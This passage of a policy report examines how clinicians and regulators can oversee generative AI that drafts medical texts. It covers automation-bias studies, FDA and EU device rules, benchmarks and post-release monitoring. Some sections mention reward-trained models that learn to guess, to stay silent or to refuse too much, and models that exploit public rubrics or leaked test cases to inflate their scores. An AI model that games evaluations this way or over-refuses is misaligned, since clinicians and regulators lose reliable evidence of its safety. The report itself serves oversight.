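Confidence flags have the most direct evidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT. The advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a red, yellow or green light for each case, based on accuracy ratings from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the benchmark figure. Flags also help only if they are accurate, and ConRad's sentence scores were little better than choosing sentences at random.

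The evidence for flagging omissions is weaker so far. Bedi and colleagues tested software that highlights source passages the summary has probably left out. Reviewers themselves marked 60.3% of omissions with the flags and 50.4% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper's main figure of 79.0% also counts omissions that the software flagged but the reviewer did not mark. Reviews took no longer with flags, but according to an automatic check, the edited summaries improved about equally with and without them. On long records, the software had to highlight 62% to 72% of the source to meet its safety target, so reviewers would still have to read most of the record.

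*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared human and AI first readers, with a human second reader in both cases. When the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that reading came from the AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI reading first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen setting.

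Wu and colleagues had one language model revise another's advice. This worked better with models from different companies than with a model reviewing its own work, but the gain was reliable only when the final reviewer was strong. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) trained a language model to flag errors by comparing each report with an image classifier's scores. Training helped least with detecting omissions, and no one has tested whether the flags help radiologists correct reports.

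Radiologists who read the image before the AI's draft have their own opinion to compare with it, but they may still abandon that opinion when it is correct. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had already committed to an answer, yet when they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. This suggests that reading the image first needn't sacrifice the benefit of AI, though it will probably reduce the time saved by drafts.

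Links from each sentence to its source make checking faster, but they can also make an error more convincing. In the same 48 cases, Chanda and colleagues separated the wrong AI answers by whether the physician thought that a cited source supported them:

| Physician's view of the citations | Kept the right answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None supported the wrong answer | 23 of 25 | 92.0% |
| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 | 34.8% |

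The physicians rated the citations themselves, and those who already found an answer persuasive may have rated its citations more generously, so the study doesn't prove that the citations caused the difference. Explanations don't always prevent errors either. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy even when it came with visual explanations. Links also can't reveal an omission, because a missing sentence has no link. In Mrs Novak's instructions, a link would help her doctor check the sentence about allergies, but it wouldn't show that the clotting test was missing.

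Random audits have the least evidence, since none of these studies tried one. They wouldn't protect patients whose texts aren't audited, but they could show whether clinicians' review is getting worse. An audit should compare drafts with signed texts to measure the share of errors clinicians caught. An auditor needs about 40 faulty drafts from each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 50%. Finding 40 takes about 800 drafts per period if 5% contain an error, or 1,600 if 2.5% do. An auditor who looked only at signed texts would need about 28,000 from each period to detect a rise in errors from 1% to 1.25%. Auditors can also overlook omissions, so they should list the important facts in the record before opening the draft.

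## Regulation and monitoring of generative AI in medicine

A hospital can choose to audit its drafts, but whether the law requires anyone to check a medical text tool depends first on whether the tool is a medical device. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, and many of the tools described so far fall outside its rules or are borderline cases. For tools that are devices, most of the rules designed for generative AI are still under discussion.

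### When a text tool is a medical device

Under US law, AI is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). The FDA doesn't typically regulate AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling and billing. The same language model can therefore be part of a medical device in one product but not in another.

In 2016 Congress took some decision support for clinicians out of the definition. Software qualifies for this exclusion if it meets four criteria:

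- It doesn't analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or monitoring instrument.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

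A model that drafts Mrs Novak's X-ray report fails the first criterion because it analyzes the image, and one that gives her advice on whether to take ibuprofen fails the third because she isn't a health professional. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's digital device policies still cover tools for patients and caregivers that meet the definition of a device.

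According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the fourth criterion concerns what the maker intends the software to enable. It doesn't require proof that clinicians check the basis for a recommendation or notice when the recommendation is wrong, and the experiments with wrong AI advice suggest that many would not.

The FDA relaxed its approach in January 2026 with guidance that replaced its 2022 version. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* notes that the new guidance kept the four criteria. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes the third criterion as a way to give clinicians several options to choose from. The FDA now also tolerates software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software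 meets the other criteria. This is enforcement discretion, meaning the FDA could apply the device rules but doesn't intend to. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA hasn't defined "clinically appropriate", so developers have to guess how far the exception goes.

The same guidance includes a new example that Covington interprets as an acknowledgement of documentation tools. The software in the example proposes a summary for the report based on findings that a radiologist has already made. A model that writes the Impression from the radiologist's Findings may therefore be exempt from rules that apply to a model that interprets the image, although a wrong Impression could do just as much harm.

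Tools that write notes can fall outside the rules because their purpose is to record the visit, but they can easily go beyond that purpose. An AI scribe that writes "doxycycline" because the doctor said it is documenting the visit, but if it suggests doxycycline because the patient is allergic to penicillin, it is helping to choose a treatment. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) advises companies to reconsider the regulatory status of documentation tools that also generate clinical content.

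MedTech Dive reports that the FDA doesn't currently regulate general chatbots either. Their makers offer them for almost any purpose, and medical advice is only one of their uses. If Mrs Novak asked the same question in an app sold to patients on warfarin, the app would probably count as a medical device. The distinction makes little sense from her point of view, since the risk of bleeding is the same in both cases.

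The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also starts from the maker's intended purpose, but it has no exclusion like the American one for advice that a clinician can check. Rule 11, as adopted, puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an independent body normally has to assess it before sale. Software goes into class III, the highest, if such a decision could cause death or irreversible harm. British law likewise depends on intended purpose. According to NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes, a product that only transcribes speech may not be a device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise it probably is. A scribe that needs no authorisation in the US could therefore have to meet device rules in Britain.

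### Two axes of risk

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. It also leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Formal policy could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). For earlier kinds of medical AI, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years after that.

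The paper describes risk on two axes. One is how far the software directs or takes action, with four positions:

- information that doesn't direct anyone, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack
- information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care
- action under a clinician's supervision
- fully autonomous action

The other axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk, although both only provide information. Autonomous software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving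 treatment for a stroke.

How a tool is classified depends on more than its wording. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that advice can become more directive as it gets more specific and personal, even without words like "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A conversation can also move from general information to instructions, so the FDA would consider how the whole exchange is likely to develop.

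The texts for Mrs Novak might fit on the axes like this. The placements are inferences from the FDA's examples, and some of these tools may not be devices at all:

| Text | Activity | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of her stay for another clinician | Information, mostly non-directive | Severe if it omits the penicillin allergy |
| Discharge instructions for her | Information that directs action | Severe, because she takes warfarin |
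| Draft X-ray report | Between information and supervised action | Severe if it misses a pneumothorax |
| Answer about ibuprofen | Information that directs action | Severe, because of the bleeding risk |

Draft radiology reports are the hardest output to classify. The FDA treats assigning a diagnosis as an action, so a draft that concludes "pneumonia" might count as a supervised action, while one that only describes the film might not. Wilson Sonsini adds that the same output may carry different risks for a patient and a professional, or for a generalist and a specialist. For example, a radiologist can check the draft against the film, but an emergency doctor who acts on it before the radiologist has looked is less able to do so.

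A supervised tool also counts as less risky on the first axis. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the two axes with ISO 14971, a standard that combines the probability of harm with its severity. On her reading, harm becomes more probable as software acts more independently, because there is less oversight. But the mammogram and aneurysm experiments showed that a supervisor can make more mistakes after seeing a wrong suggestion. A supervised tool should therefore count as less risky only to the extent that its supervisors have been shown to catch errors. Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA may evaluate the clinician and the AI as a team, which would allow for this.

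### Benchmarks, then clinical confirmation

Developers have usually tested medical software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. For generative AI, the range may be too large for that to be practical, according to a paper quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The FDA is considering an approach modelled loosely on how doctors qualify, with benchmarks in place of exams and clinical confirmation in place of supervised practice. Developers would test the finished product, including its instructions, safeguards and interface, because results for the underlying model alone don't show how the product behaves.

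The paper proposes ten elements for the benchmarks, and developers would choose those that fit the device. Five of them, as Innolitics describes them, bear directly on problems with rewards:

| Element | What tests would look for | Why it matters after reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | Too little or too much urgency | Easy points can make up for a missed emergency |
| Limits of the tool's role | Drifting out of scope, and refusing too much | Penalising only harmful statements favours silence |
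| Calibration | False confidence on contested or outdated information | A right-or-wrong reward pays for guessing |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions and hasty conclusions | Exam questions already state the important facts |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording and long conversations | Many rewards score a single reply |

The developer would set the methods and pass marks in advance. Graders, including any that are language models, would have to be independent of both the company that sells the device and the developer of the model.

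Independent grading can still overrate a reward-trained model. Suppose a company trains its report writer with another company's model as the judge, and the evaluators then choose that same judge as the grader. The grader is commercially independent, but training has already reinforced whatever it mistakenly credits, so the grades will be too high. Evaluators should use a different model from the training judge and have clinicians check a sample of the grades.

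Published benchmarks pose a similar problem, because a developer can use a public rubric as a reward, and the score is then a poor guide to how the model answers other questions. Innolitics says the FDA is considering shared tests, which would let its reviewers compare products. The FDA recognises that test material can leak into training data. According to Wilson Sonsini, it asks whether outside organisations could keep test cases secret and run part of the assessment.

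Options for clinical confirmation range from a test on past patients through shadow deployment to a prospective study, which the FDA wouldn't require for every device. The agency hasn't settled how many cases a developer would need or what standard the device would have to meet. The standard could be a panel of qualified clinicians, the median clinician in practice, or the care patients would get without the device, and the choice could decide whether the device passes. For example, a hospital's radiologists might make serious errors in 2% of cases, while its emergency doctors, reading films alone at night, make them in 10%. AI drafts with serious errors in 5% of cases would fail against the radiologists but pass against the night-time care.

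### Confidential files and a trade with monitoring

A company that builds a device on someone else's foundation model (a general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks) may know little about how the supplier trained it. The FDA suggests that the supplier could send the agency a confidential file, called a Foundation Model Device Master File, which device makers could cite with permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive, compares this to the way a gel capsule maker can tell the FDA what is in the capsule without telling the drug company.

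The file could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, results for different groups of patients and commitments to give notice of updates. Neither Hall Render nor Innolitics lists the reward, the rubric or the judge among the contents, but these would be worth adding because two versions of a model trained on the same data can behave very differently under different rewards. The file would be voluntary, and the FDA concedes that suppliers have little incentive to disclose. It also wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, so each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

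The most consequential idea in the paper is that the FDA could accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The FDA is considering this, and Innolitics, a consultancy that sells regulatory services to device makers, argues strongly for it. A study before release covers one version of the model in one population, while monitoring continues through updates and can find failures that nobody predicted. Relying more on monitoring also reduces companies' costs before they have any income.

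The weakness in this argument is that patients bear the risk until monitoring finds the problem. That may be acceptable for a draft that a specialist checks against the source every time, but it is harder to defend for advice to patients at home, where the company may never learn what happened to them. Lenz also doubts that the FDA will make the trade. The FDA has already said that data collected after release could fill gaps in the evidence for other devices, but in her experience it has been reluctant to act on this.

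### What the FDA has authorised so far

By September 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that it considers generative, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. The FDA still seems not to have authorised a generative device by early December.

Innolitics appears to contradict this, because it says a language model enables a tool from the company UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The two claims may rely on different definitions. In a 2024 document, the FDA reserved the term "GenAI-enabled device" for devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality. Innolitics says UpDoc's tool converses with the patient but follows a fixed protocol underneath, so the FDA may not regard the language model as integral.

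Two tools that draft chest X-ray reports have breakthrough designation from the FDA (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). One received the designation in March 2026 and comes from Cognita, a company founded by Stanford researchers and since bought by the practice Radiology Partners. The other is Aidoc's First Read, whose designation was announced in June and covers only the detection and description of four life-threatening findings.

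Nearly 1,300 products have the FDA's breakthrough designation, which gives their makers more frequent contact with the agency, priority in review and, where appropriate, more flexible trial designs. The designation is not clearance, and the companies can't sell the two drafting tools until the FDA authorises them. Radiologists already use both tools in research studies that ethics boards have approved, so patients can encounter them before the FDA authorises either.

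Report-drafting models are difficult for the FDA to evaluate, partly because a report can contain thousands of possible findings. A conventional detection tool looks for one or a few, and the developer can test each. Cognita's chief executive told Palmer that testing every possible finding this way would be infeasible. Eun Kyoung Hong, who led the reader studies described earlier, told Palmer that she has evaluated more than ten drafting models and generally found them weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely. A developer could test common and dangerous findings one by one and sample the rest, but this would provide little evidence of how well the model handles rare findings.

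A pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) offers another route, in which companies collect data from real use without needing authorisation before release. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent. Innolitics reports that licensed clinicians supervise every patient, receive safety alerts and can take over treatment. Limbic excludes patients with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or eating disorders, and frail patients over 80. These restrictions make the exemption easier to justify, but good results wouldn't apply to the patients most likely to come to harm.

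### Disagreements over the FDA's ideas

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, and their advice differed widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Almost everyone agrees on "risk-based" oversight, a phrase that both industry groups and the AMA, which represents physicians, use. They disagree about who should be responsible and how much evidence a given risk requires.

In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that provider groups want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of their devices, because developers are best placed to evaluate them. This is a fair answer to companies that rely on a clinician's signature as their main safeguard. A developer chooses the reward and can see how it affected the model, while a doctor sees only the draft. But a developer can't see whether a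 hospital gives its staff enough time to check the drafts, so some responsibility must stay with the hospital.

In an earlier consultation on how AI devices perform in practice, patients asked for stronger reporting after release, medical groups said manufacturers should do the reporting, and device companies opposed new requirements, according to MedTech Dive. 24x7 reports that the American Hospital Association wanted the FDA to focus on higher-risk devices and consider the limited resources of rural hospitals.

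In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence a device needs, but not as a new classification that would determine its legal route to market. The Chamber asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could now place similar tools differently. It also warns that sharp boundaries would tempt companies to design products around the boundary instead of the risk. These requests are sensible, since even a draft X-ray report is hard to place on the axes.

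The Chamber's argument about tools for patients is less convincing. It doesn't want the FDA to presume that a tool is riskier because patients use it, and argues that the safeguards between the output and any clinical decision matter more. That works for a tool that collects questions for the next appointment. But Mrs Novak has no such safeguard when she asks about ibuprofen at home, and participants in the Oxford study were poor at telling a chatbot's right suggestions from its wrong ones. It seems reasonable for the FDA to presume that a tool for patients is riskier unless the company shows that its product is an exception.

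The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency" and prefers tests of defined tasks, since passing a test of general medical skill could suggest that a model is good at tasks it was never tested on. The large differences between exam scores and scores for open advice support this objection. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt whether the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In January 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) had already reported a dispute over the FDA's powers, in which the device lobby AdvaMed considered the agency's existing tools sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new pathways.

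### Monitoring a reward-trained model

Developers and hospitals don't have to wait for this debate to end before they plan their monitoring. A sound plan for a reward-trained model would have five parts. For a device that the FDA has authorised, they have the following status in US law:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Rerun fixed test cases | Under discussion at the FDA |
| Have clinicians review a sample of real outputs | Under discussion at the FDA |
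| Report incidents | Duty for deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, normally within 30 days |
| Set limits that trigger withdrawal | No general duty to set limits, but makers must report withdrawals that reduce a health risk |
| Disclose changes to the reward or judge | No specific duty, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission or an agreed plan |

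The five duties apply only to devices. If a scribe or summary tool doesn't meet the definition of a device, a hospital would have to write all five into its contract with the supplier.

A fixed set of test cases should include those that the reward is likely to handle badly, such as a film with no earlier film, a consolidation whose side matters, a summary that needs to mention a follow-up test and a question with a missing fact. Invented and missing statements need separate scores, so that an improvement in one can't hide a decline in the other. The hospital or an outside body should keep the cases secret from the developer, who could otherwise train on them. The tests should run on a schedule as well as after announced updates, because a cloud supplier can change a model without notice. Innolitics has proposed running such tests every night. Current quality rules don't cover this well because,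 as Lenz explains, they require new checks when the maker changes the design, but performance can drift without such a change.

**Sampled review.** Independent clinicians compare a random sample of drafts with the source. The size of the sample determines how quickly they notice a problem. Suppose a hospital group produces 10,000 drafts a month and 2% have a serious error. An update then doubles the rate to 4%, which adds 200 faulty drafts a month. The group pauses the tool if the number of faulty drafts in the monthly sample reaches a set limit:

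| Drafts reviewed each month | Limit | Chance of a false alarm in a month | Chance of noticing the doubling in a month | Extra faulty drafts before the pause, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9 | 2% | 41% | 490 |
| 800 | 25 | 2% | 92% | 220 |

These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every serious error, so the real delay would be longer. With the smaller sample, which leaves more uncertainty before release, monitoring would let through nearly 500 additional faulty drafts even if it worked as planned, although clinicians would correct some of them before signing.

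A language model could review every draft instead of a sample, and the FDA asks whether this kind of supervision could help. The supervising model would first need its own evaluation, because one that missed omissions as often as the judges in Fox and colleagues' tests would approve incomplete drafts.

Incident reports can reveal kinds of error that the test cases don't contain, but they can't provide an error rate because many incidents go unreported. For example, if a patient's instructions leave out a clotting test and she misses it and later has a bleed, nobody may connect the bleed with the omission. Hospitals should keep the draft, the signed text and the version of the model so that investigators can tell whether the model or the editor made the mistake.

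Before a tool is released, the hospital and the developer should agree on the conditions for withdrawing it, while neither yet depends on it. As in a clinical trial, they need a limit on the error rate and a short list of events that stop the tool at once. Someone must have the authority to switch it off, and staff need a way to work without it. Going back to the previous version is often the least disruptive choice, but this is possible only if the supplier keeps that version available.

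Retraining with a different reward or judge can alter a model's behaviour even when its name, instructions and interface stay the same. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, changing the judge was enough to make a difference. A useful notice to hospitals would therefore state the parts of the reward and their weights, the judge and its version, any changes to the rubric, and whether clinicians' edits have become training data. It would also give results on the fixed cases before and after the change.

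The FDA's existing predetermined change control plans could cover some of these changes. In such a plan, the maker describes future modifications and how it will test them. If the FDA agrees to the plan, the maker doesn't need a new submission for each modification. A plan might allow the maker to add rubric criteria about missed emergencies, provided that invented findings don't increase on the fixed cases. Hall Render warns that changes to generative AI are hard to specify in advance. The maker may not control them if the foundation model's supplier changes its own reward. Device makers therefore need contracts that entitle them to notice of such changes and let them keep using the old version until they have tested the new one.
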